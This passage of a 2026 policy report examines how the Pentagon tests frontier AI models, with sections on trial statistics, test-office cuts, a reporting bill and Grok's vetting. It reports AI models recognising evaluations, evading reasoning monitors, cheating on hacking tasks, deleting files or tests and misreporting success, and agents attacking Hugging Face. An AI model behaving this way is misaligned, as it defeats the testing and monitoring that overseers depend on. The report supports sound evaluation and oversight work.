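The Senate failed to take up the wider bill on 14 July, when a procedural vote of 50 to 46 fell short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212 eight days later. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) explained in September that the Senate could still negotiate with the House using only the committee's draft, so the failed vote didn't necessarily end the provisions on autonomous weapons. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, which suggests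 that Congress hadn't yet passed a final version.

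## What defence testing can and cannot measure in a general-purpose model

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests for the weapons it covers, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials, so testers have to choose both. For ordinary equipment, a short formula gives a good estimate of how many trials they need, but it relies on assumptions that frontier models tend to break.

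### How many faultless trials it takes

Suppose testers give a model files on possible targets, and an expert who knows the right answers marks each of its judgements. Let R be the model's reliability, the chance that it judges any one file correctly. If one judgement has no effect on the next, the chance of two correct judgements in a row is R × R, and the chance of n in a row is Rⁿ.

Now suppose the model gets every file right. It may be very reliable, or it may be mediocre and lucky. To make luck an unlikely explanation, testers choose a confidence level C, often 95 per cent, and run enough trials that a model of reliability R would have only a 1 − C chance of a perfect score. (A worse model would have an even smaller chance.) That means Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

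n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.99) is about 298.1. For 99.9 per cent reliability, they need 2,995. At this confidence level, dividing three by the allowed failure rate gives a good approximation.

| Reliability to show | Faultless trials needed | Trials a day for 30 days | Expected errors in 1,000 targets | Expected errors in 13,000 strikes |
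|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 99% | 299 | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 100 | 1 | 13 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The last two columns use the scale of the 2026 campaign against Iran, which had roughly 1,000 Claude-generated targets on the first day and 13,000 strikes in 38 days, a total that Kane and Chaudhry take from Pentagon data. The final column assumes that a model proposed every target, which probably overstates the model's share. The columns show what each level of reliability would mean at that pace, not how well Claude performed. The pace is rising. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day.

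A model that is 99.9 per cent reliable would still have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in a day of 1,000 targets. If commanders wanted a 95 per cent chance of a day without errors, testers would need about 58,400 faultless trials to show that the model met that standard.

Testing a model to 99.9 per cent within the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models would be demanding but not unrealistic. It would take about 100 expert-marked trials a day, including weekends. If each took half an hour to mark, six or seven full-time experts could keep up. But those trials would provide evidence about only one task. Finding tanks in a desert and judging whether a building is still a barracks, for example, would each need separate trials.

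Labs could fairly object that the test is harsh. After a single error, testers must start again or extend the test to about 4,740 trials in total, the number needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability with one failure allowed. A model that averaged one error in 10,000 cases, ten times better than required, would still fail the zero-error test about a quarter of the time. Programme staff under time pressure would be tempted to explain away a single failure.

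### A model that changes after the test

The formula applies to a system that does not change. Strictly, testers should start again from zero with each new version of a model, because a version that is better on average may still make new mistakes. If the department replaced its model every three months and tested each new one for 30 days, testing would take a third as long as the model's time in service.

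Changing the filter or background instructions can alter a model's answers after its training is finished, even if the model itself stays the same.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons why results from particular tests don't generalise well. It also warns that some systems keep learning in use, so they change after testing even if nobody updates them.

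### Three thousand trials that count as three hundred

Writing 2,995 realistic target files is slow, so testers might instead write 300 and produce ten versions of each by changing the place names and the weather. If the model always gets all ten versions of a file right or all ten wrong, the testers have the evidence of only 300 trials, which supports 99 per cent reliability instead of 99.9. In practice the versions would probably agree most of the time, so the reliability the tests could support would be somewhere between those two figures.

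Errors can also cluster in live use. A model that mistakes a certain kind of water tower for a radar mast might make no errors for weeks, then make fifty in one night over a city with many of those towers. Commanders who relied on an accurate average of one error in 1,000 would still have a poor idea of what to expect.

Trials of AI agents can interfere with each other directly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents had been communicating and collaborating before some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

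### Trials that don't resemble the work

The trials also have to contain the same mix of cases as the real work. This is fairly easy for an aircraft because engineers know from physics that its behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound. They test carefully there, and elsewhere they can safely estimate what happens between two tested speeds.

The Department of Defense explains that for most machine learning models, no theory predicts where behaviour will change suddenly. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and a model can fail anywhere, even in the middle of conditions it seemed to handle well. The department's testers conclude that the usual method of spacing out trials and inferring the results between them makes these systems look more predictable than they are.

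A model's measured rate of factual errors depends heavily on the questions testers choose. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual queries. When the questions were about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. A tester who had only asked for summaries would not have seen these error rates. The rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform in a headquarters, because the models tested are now old and HalluLens requires answers from memory, which is harder than summarising a report that the user supplies.

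In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing what the other side had chosen. The signal and the action didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as verbal descriptions, with no numbers to show which was more severe.

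Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline it won six of eight, and Payne describes it as a "calculated hawk" that was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence.

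Payne's sample is small, his models are out of date, and a game with a winner may encourage aggression that an adviser to a real commander wouldn't show. The result is still a serious warning for testers. Suppose they had run 299 open-ended crises with GPT-5.2 and seen no reckless escalation. The formula would give them 95 per cent confidence in 99 per cent reliability, but that figure would not apply to a crisis with a deadline, even if they ran 3,000 more open-ended ones.

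Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, so its average performance on typical inputs doesn't predict how it will perform against them. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a public contest held that November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 2.8 per cent of attempts succeeded, but an attacker with that chance on each of 25 independent tries would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once.

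The Department of Defense measures worst-case performance separately. Testers attack the model repeatedly and use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. This finds many more faults than random trials would, but it doesn't produce a confidence level. If the testers fail, it could be because the model is strong or because they weren't good enough.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

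A frontier model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when Anthropic's researchers were evaluating it, and sometimes told them so. According to Forkast, the research group Apollo found signs of this awareness in 41.1 per cent of its samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Two months later, OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

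A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. The damage the 41.1 per cent could do can also be estimated. Suppose a model passed 2,995 trials, recognised 41.1 per cent of them as tests, and would have behaved perfectly in those whatever its real habits. If testers discarded those trials, the loss would be small, because the remaining 1,764 would still show about 99.8 per cent reliability.

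Testers can't be sure which trials to throw out. They can count those in which a model mentions the test in its reasoning or otherwise shows that it has recognised it, but a model might recognise a test without showing any sign. If it recognised nearly all of them, a perfect score would mostly show that it knows how to pass. OpenAI partly accepts this point. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

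Military exercises might have an advantage here. They run for days with real equipment and radio traffic, so they would be harder for a model to distinguish from a war than a laboratory question would be. Exercises with invented countries and a numbered list of injects (the events that organisers feed to the players) would lose much of this advantage.

### Passing by cheating

The formula also depends on the marker, because a failure counts only if someone notices it. To measure how often pass marks mislead, Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The other passes came from methods such as looking up published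 solutions or reading the answer from files in the test system.

Under the strictest warning against cheating, Kouremetis's measure of the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more with a warning than without one. An Army tester who looked only at whether models passed would have overrated the average model's hacking ability by more than half.

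Earlier checks had found much less cheating. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency, NIST, found it in only 0.3 per cent of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Differences in models and tools may explain some of the gap, as may the difficulty of detecting cheating. NIST confirmed the cases it reported by human review but warned that its tool could have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own cyber tests and also described its rates as lower bounds. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

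Gray Swan tests for cheating on more ordinary jobs. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An AI assistant working for a supply officer could easily do the same.

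| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Google and xAI all supply GenAI.mil, though the versions there may differ from those tested. A buyer could learn a lot from these results because the models' scores differ so widely. The results are much less useful for certifying a good model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test clearly separates it from Grok 4.7 but can't establish that it cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred.

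A perfect score needs the same caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a very large improvement, but how reliable it shows Astra to be depends on the number of cases. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 6 per cent, and 299 would put it below 1 per cent. These limits would apply only to situations like those in the test.

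### Faults that testers can expect to find

Testing finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If a model fails in one case out of 20, a run of 299 representative trials is almost certain to reveal the fault. The same run has about a 3 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Ordinary defence tests should therefore be good at detecting common faults, such as confusing two units with similar names or losing track of events when a tenth of the messages are garbled. Testers can also compare vendors on the same files and check whether officers notice the model's errors.

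Defence tests are likely to miss rare faults and any that appear only when the model treats the situation as real. They will also miss faults in tasks that nobody tested, which is a bigger problem for a general-purpose model than for a radar. For example, a sergeant who trusts a model to summarise reports may well ask it which house to search. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers. It suggests that testers may have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably besides the one in the requirement.

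### The Pentagon's guidance for generative AI

The Pentagon has good written procedures for the operational testing of AI, but they leave out frontier models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the operational test office issued in December 2024, focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". Under a paragraph on scope, the manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The office promised to update it when test procedures for them matured. (It nevertheless tells testers to plan for hallucinations, the inventions that generative models are known for.)

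The developmental testers' guidebook followed in February 2025. It describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". It explains generative models in about a page and leaves the problems of testing them to future releases. That page was already out of date, since it gives the largest Llama model 70 billion parameters and Meta had released one with 405 billion the previous July. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, came out in September 2025 and covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. In April 2026, the office's web page, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, listed no new updates.

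The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, started earlier and has done more. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it gave the data company Scale AI a one-year contract in February 2024 to build a framework for testing language models, including test sets for military tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (Department of Defense, 2024), a set of slides from the office that same month, describes separate tests for a model alone, for the same model inside a larger system, and for the whole capability on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. It also lists reward hacking, the technical name for much of the cheating described above, as a difficulty.

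In December 2024 the CDAO published a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI, to help the department carry out an earlier memorandum of guidelines (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). Someone buying a frontier model could therefore get official help with thinking about its risks. But two days earlier the operational test office had excluded such models from its detailed test procedures.

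NSPM-11 should eventually fill the gap, since the White House's 120-day deadline for standard testing methods fell on 3 October 2026. Civilian agencies are also working on it. In July, NIST unveiled an AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unseen questions are useful to any tester because a model can't have been trained on the answers.

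### Testing a job instead of a model

Defenders of military testing can accept nearly all of these objections and, like Khlaaf and Myers West, ask testers to judge a model only for a particular use. They would then keep testing the model and monitor its performance in that use.

Limiting a model to a narrow task does the most to make its test results informative. If software restricts the model to sorting vehicles in photographs from one type of drone, testers can collect photographs that closely resemble those it will handle in use. The same number of trials then provides much better evidence of how it will perform. The restriction also removes some of the flexibility that made the model worth buying, and a busy headquarters will keep asking for it to be relaxed.

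Testers can also assess the model together with the officers who check its output. Suppose the model is 99 per cent reliable and the officers catch nine of every ten errors. The team is then 99.9 per cent reliable, if the officers don't introduce errors of their own. Testers would have to measure the officers' performance when they are tired and working at a realistic pace, since Kane and Chaudhry point out that people tend to defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

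Continuous testing deals with updates, and the manual for older kinds of AI already describes most of what it would need. Testers keep a set of realistic cases that the developer never sees, and add to it over time. They also automate as many tests as possible. When the right answers are known in advance, automation could reduce 2,995 trials from a month's work to an afternoon's. Programme managers decide beforehand which changes will trigger new tests. None of these practices depends on supervised learning, so the Pentagon could apply them to frontier models without waiting for the science to mature.

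Monitoring covers what the tests missed. The manual calls for testers to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version when a system misbehaves. There is evidence that monitoring can find rare problems in real work. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. They found severe cases of misreported success in around 2 per cent of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitors at a similar rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes one session in which the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then announced that the conversion was complete. Live sessions are by definition representative of real use, and a model has less reason to suspect that they are tests.

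Monitoring, like learning by use, suits office work much better than targeting. By the time monitors can measure an error rate from strikes, people have died in them, and investigators may need months to learn whether a destroyed building matched its description in the file.

A safer version would compare the model with human analysts on real files, with no one acting on the model's answers. At the pace of the first day over Iran, three days would produce about 3,000 cases. Collecting that many in peacetime would take much longer. An expert would also have to decide whether the model or the analyst was right each time they disagreed.

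## Whether the Pentagon has the testers, time and will to enforce rigor

Comparing a frontier model with human analysts requires experts to mark the answers and someone independent to check the marking. The Pentagon's operational test office does that kind of checking for weapons. On 27 May 2025, seven weeks before the Pentagon announced its contracts with four AI labs, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut more than half its staff.

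### The test office after the cut

Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an order from Hegseth, left the office with 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. It also ended contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

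Counts of the original staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts. The table is from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Group | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
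|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 posts it lost. Critics tend to quote the low point. A letter to Hegseth from the Democrats Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, released in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), describes a fall from 126 posts to 30 and also cites GAO. The cyber group has almost fully recovered. That is good news for testing frontier models, because attacking a model is probably closer to that group's usual work than to any other group's, although none of the groups specialises in AI.

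The office also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says staffing was not the only reason. Dividing programmes by civilian posts gives about three per post before the order, nearly six at the low point and just under four in January.

The office has also lost expertise, which those averages don't show. Its action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Action officers have an interest in saying their office needs more people, but they are also the most likely to know. GAO agreed that the office had less capacity for oversight, but its finding concerns a higher risk, not any particular weapon that went wrong.

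The office lost more than staff. When the contractor support stopped, it lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data. It also lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee just as the Pentagon was preparing to put more frontier models on classified networks. And it lost its senior executives, who had given it more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes, so a tester who has to tell a general that a programme isn't ready now holds a lower rank.

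The office sees even less of the newest equipment. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid some tests. A chatbot bought as a commercial service is even further from the office's usual work, because the office's oversight list is made up of weapon programmes.

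### The money for 2027

The Pentagon's operational testing office lost staff before its funding fell. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists funding for operational testing at $348.7 million in fiscal year 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. The often-repeated claim that Hegseth cut the budget by almost 80 per cent therefore fits his plan better than what Congress provided in 2026.

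Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that Congress gave the office about $18 million more than the White House had requested for that year. Negotiators from both chambers wrote of "the need to prevent catastrophic failure". They gave Hegseth two months after the bill was signed to report on the cuts and explain how the Pentagon would still test rigorously and independently. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, by May 2026 the department had supplied neither a justification nor the analysis that Congress had required.

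In April 2026 the department asked for $112.4 million for its operational test office in 2027, two-thirds less than in 2026. The cut would save about $224 million, well short of the $300 million a year that Hegseth had promised. The same request would raise total funding for research, development and testing by 63 per cent, to $343.7 billion.

The request may also conflict with a law that Congress passed after the 2025 order. The law requires the Secretary to ask for enough money for the director's legal duties. Warren and Norcross think GAO's audit shows that the department isn't complying. Their claim goes a little further than the audit, because the office was still analysing its workload in June 2026 and nobody had established how much money would be enough.

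Lawmakers have objected to the cut but have so far reversed little of it. A June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) offered the office $127.4 million, $15 million above the request but still 62 per cent below the 2026 figure. The full House Appropriations Committee approved the defence spending bill by 34 votes to 27 later that month (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

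The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated a draft of its own bill 15 November, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final amount at that point. The sums at stake are tiny relative to the bill. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for defence, and the office's entire 2026 budget equals about 0.03 per cent of that.

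The House is also considering changes to how the office works. Its 2027 defence policy bill has one section on the office's deputy directors and another on a test and evaluation repository, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. GAO had raised both subjects in its audit.

### Test reports behind a login

By 31 July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them, even those that had been public for years. An official said the department was worried that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

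The worry is reasonable, since a modern model could read forty years of test reports in an afternoon and find patterns that a human analyst would miss. But adversaries have presumably kept copies of the old reports, so removing them now mostly affects people who didn't. Defense News describes online publication as a legal obligation, but the passage of law that Warren and Norcross quote requires only that the director send Congress an unclassified version.

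Much of what outsiders know about the Patriot's friendly fire problem comes from reports like these. If the office found that a frontier model omitted friendly units from its summaries, Congress should still hear about it, but civilian users of the same model and rival labs whose models had the same fault might not.

### The Pentagon's defence of a smaller office

Hegseth argues that the office was repeating other people's work and delaying weapons that troops needed. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test teams, so a programme could have to satisfy its service's testers and then a second set of officials at the Pentagon. If the weapon works, troops go without it for as long as the second review takes.

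GAO's findings offer some support for this. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In an earlier audit, from December 2025, it criticised the Pentagon's test policies for falling short of the practices that get useful equipment to troops on time, which is evidence that the old system wasn't working well.

GAO instead wanted testers involved earlier and testing in quick, repeated rounds, which would suit frontier models. That approach needs testers available throughout a project, and an office with half as many people will find it harder to provide them.

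The duplication is also partly deliberate, because a service's testers work for the service that wants the weapon, and the central office exists to check them. Some repeated tests are surely wasteful, and a careful review could find them. Warren and Norcross have asked to see the review behind Hegseth's order, including any contribution from the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Pentagon acknowledged was involved.

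Hegseth told the office to keep only the duties that the law requires, and this could matter more for AI than the number of posts. The law is most detailed on large, traditional weapon programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, because the office now has more discretion over them. Frontier models are newer than either, so an office that does only what the law requires may have little reason to look at them.

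### Who else could test a frontier model

The services' testers are the largest remaining group, and they know the jobs a model would do. An Army tester can tell whether a summary of radio traffic has left out something important. But the services may be cutting back too. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how his plans for the central office accounted for the services "reducing their test and evaluation capabilities".

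The CDAO was already working on tests for language models in early 2024 and knows more about them than the other testers do. But it has to meet Hegseth's 30-day target, which makes it hard for the office to say that a model needs another three months. Its responsible AI staff was still badly short of people in February 2026 and could hardly provide an independent check.

The National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to protect AI systems from theft and attack. Its specialists would be valuable for testing whether an enemy could plant instructions in a document that a model reads, but they are a less natural choice for judging whether a model ranks targets correctly when nobody is attacking it.

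Testing one task to 99.9 per cent reliability in 30 days would occupy roughly six or seven experts if people marked every answer. If three labs each released a new model every three months and the Pentagon tested ten important tasks on each model, it would run 120 of these tests a year, which would require about 65 experts working full time. The operational test office, which covers everything from submarines to satellites, had 45 civilian posts in January 2026.

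The office reviews tests but others run most of them, so it wouldn't have to supply all 65 people. Automated grading could also greatly reduce the number needed for tasks with known answers. And 65 experts is not many for a department with about three million people. The Pentagon has the resources to test frontier models properly if it chooses to, so the shortage seems to reflect its priorities more than its means.

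### Deadlines for methods and demonstrations

NSPM-11 should have made some of these choices easier, since it required standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risks by 3 October 2026. Good methods would specify how many trials a model needs, who scores them and which updates require a new test. They would also let one agency rely on another's results instead of repeating the tests.

Applying the methods is harder than writing them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither says which office is responsible for assurance nor directs any money to it. So although named officials were responsible for meeting the deadline to write the methods, none were named for the testing. If a service deployed a model without following the methods, it isn't obvious whose job it would be to object.

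This is part of Kane and Chaudhry's wider argument that the Pentagon has done the easy half of a reform. A secretary can remove a rule with a memorandum, as Hegseth did when he gave the Barrier Removal Board its power to waive requirements. Evaluating AI takes staff, computers, secure rooms and lawyers, some of which take years to acquire. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely, but they predict that without these resources, adoption will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

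The prediction already looks doubtful for office work, since more than half of the department's workforce has used GenAI.mil. It could still be right about operations, because a headquarters that reorganises its planning around a model needs to know when the model fails, whereas trying a chatbot takes only a few minutes.

The department's priority AI projects might have provided some evidence about operations, but they missed their July deadline for first demonstrations. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the demonstrations should have shown small teams competing and improving their systems in quick rounds, in conditions close to real operations. By 18 August the department had said nothing about the projects' progress.

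The missed deadline is weak evidence about safety, because the demonstrations were meant to show what the systems could do. An official may have delayed them for a good reason, such as a model that kept making mistakes. But the case for fast deployment depends on learning quickly from use, and outsiders have not seen the results that were supposed to show this learning. Without a public account of what happened, they also cannot tell whether the delay was sensible or the project failed.

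### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, have proposed making the labs supply some of the missing evidence. They want to use the Pentagon's buying power to obtain information about frontier models before Congress regulates the whole industry. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is the clearest attempt so far to impose safety requirements through military purchasing.

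The title reflects the sponsors' different concerns. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working to steal sensitive technology and that the Pentagon needed to be able to stop insider threats. Gillibrand worried about powerful AI being deployed "without commonsense guardrails". The bill addresses both concerns by treating a model that evades its safeguards as a security risk to be reported, much like an employee who copies secret files.

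It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The labs' 2025 contracts were each worth up to $200 million, which would put them above the threshold if the regulations count the maximum value. If they count only money spent, a lab could hold a large contract for some time before the rules applied to it.

| What the company would do | Deadline | What this would add for a typical lab |
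|---|---|---|
| Describe its security practices and who has access to the model's weights and training | Set by the regulations | A duty to give the Pentagon details that labs mostly keep private |
| Disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviours | Set by the regulations | A duty to report what labs now choose whether to publish |
| Certify that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days | Regular updates between model releases |
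| Report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights | Within 72 hours of discovery | A fixed deadline |
| Report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model | Within seven days of finding that the issue is material | A fixed deadline, including for models already in use |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission.)

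The rules on behaviour would add the most to what labs do now. Labs such as OpenAI already publish long system cards when they release a model, and some are frank about bad results. But a lab decides what goes into its system card, and it learns much about the model after the card is published. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face. No military system was involved, but under the bill a covered company would probably have had to tell the Pentagon about such an attack within a week of deciding it was material.

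That last condition is a weakness. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model has been switching off a monitoring tool, and spend six weeks working out whether it matters. The seven days would not begin until mid-April, and the model could have spent those six weeks summarising intelligence. A firm deadline for the company's decision would close most of this gap.

The bill could also discourage labs from looking for problems. A lab that searches its records thoroughly will find more evasions than one that barely looks, so its report to its customer will look worse. The required account of a company's practices might help if officials used it to question labs that reported no incidents but had done little checking. Officials would also need to treat a long list of small problems as a sign of care, which buyers don't usually do.

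The reporting rules also would not set a standard that a model has to meet. Under these rules, a company could disclose that its model had evaded safeguards 40 times and still keep its contract. The bill leaves guidance on good practice voluntary, so the Pentagon would have to decide how to respond when a company reports a problem.

Even so, the bill suits a department that is short of testers, because the labs would do most of the work. If the bill covered all eight companies with classified agreements, officials would receive at least 32 certifications a year, plus incident reports. A small team could read those and use them to choose which models to test first, but it would still need its own testers to check whether the reports were true.

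The bill was a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October 2026. If it became law, the Secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. Even if the president had signed it on 1 January 2027, the rules might not have existed until the end of June. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, the Pentagon could deploy several new models in that time.

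## How Grok was vetted for military use

Requiring labs to report faults, as the Banks–Gillibrand bill would, helps only if officials act on the reports. The best public example of how the Pentagon responds to faults in a frontier model is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. By February 2026, people in three parts of the government had reportedly found serious faults in it, and the Pentagon approved it for classified work anyway.

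### The posts of July 2025 and the award

On 8 July 2025 the version of Grok that answers users on X, Musk's social network, spent hours praising Adolf Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler", endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*, 2025).

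xAI told lawmakers that the language model itself wasn't to blame. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, wrote that an update the day before had accidentally reactivated old instructions, which made the bot too inclined to mirror its users. This is plausible, but it isn't very reassuring for a military customer. By xAI's own account, a mistake in the surrounding software had changed how Grok behaved overnight, without any retraining.

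Six days after the posts, the CDAO announced an award to xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). The award alone didn't clear Grok for use on any network.

Ten House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 18 July to ask whether the department had independently audited Grok since the posts, and whether it had verified that Musk couldn't alter the government version on his own. The Pentagon later raised much the same worry about Anthropic.

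Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote on 10 September to ask how xAI was chosen, whether officials had discussed the contract with Elon Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be accountable for any failures. Her office's summary, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" when the department had been considering other companies for months. According to an article on her office's website, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, xAI hadn't been in the running before March 2025.

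DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that the Pentagon would say only that it replies to members of Congress directly. DefenseScoop also noted that no contracting records for any of the four awards were online. Without those records, the claim that xAI was a late addition rests largely on the word of a former official. Even if xAI was added late, it may still have deserved the award.

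### A civilian agency tests Grok

The General Services Administration (GSA) was considering Grok for civilian agencies at the same time. Its leaders met xAI in early June and were keen. "We kept saying, 'Are you sure?'" one employee told Wired, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*. But xAI wasn't included when the GSA announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August.

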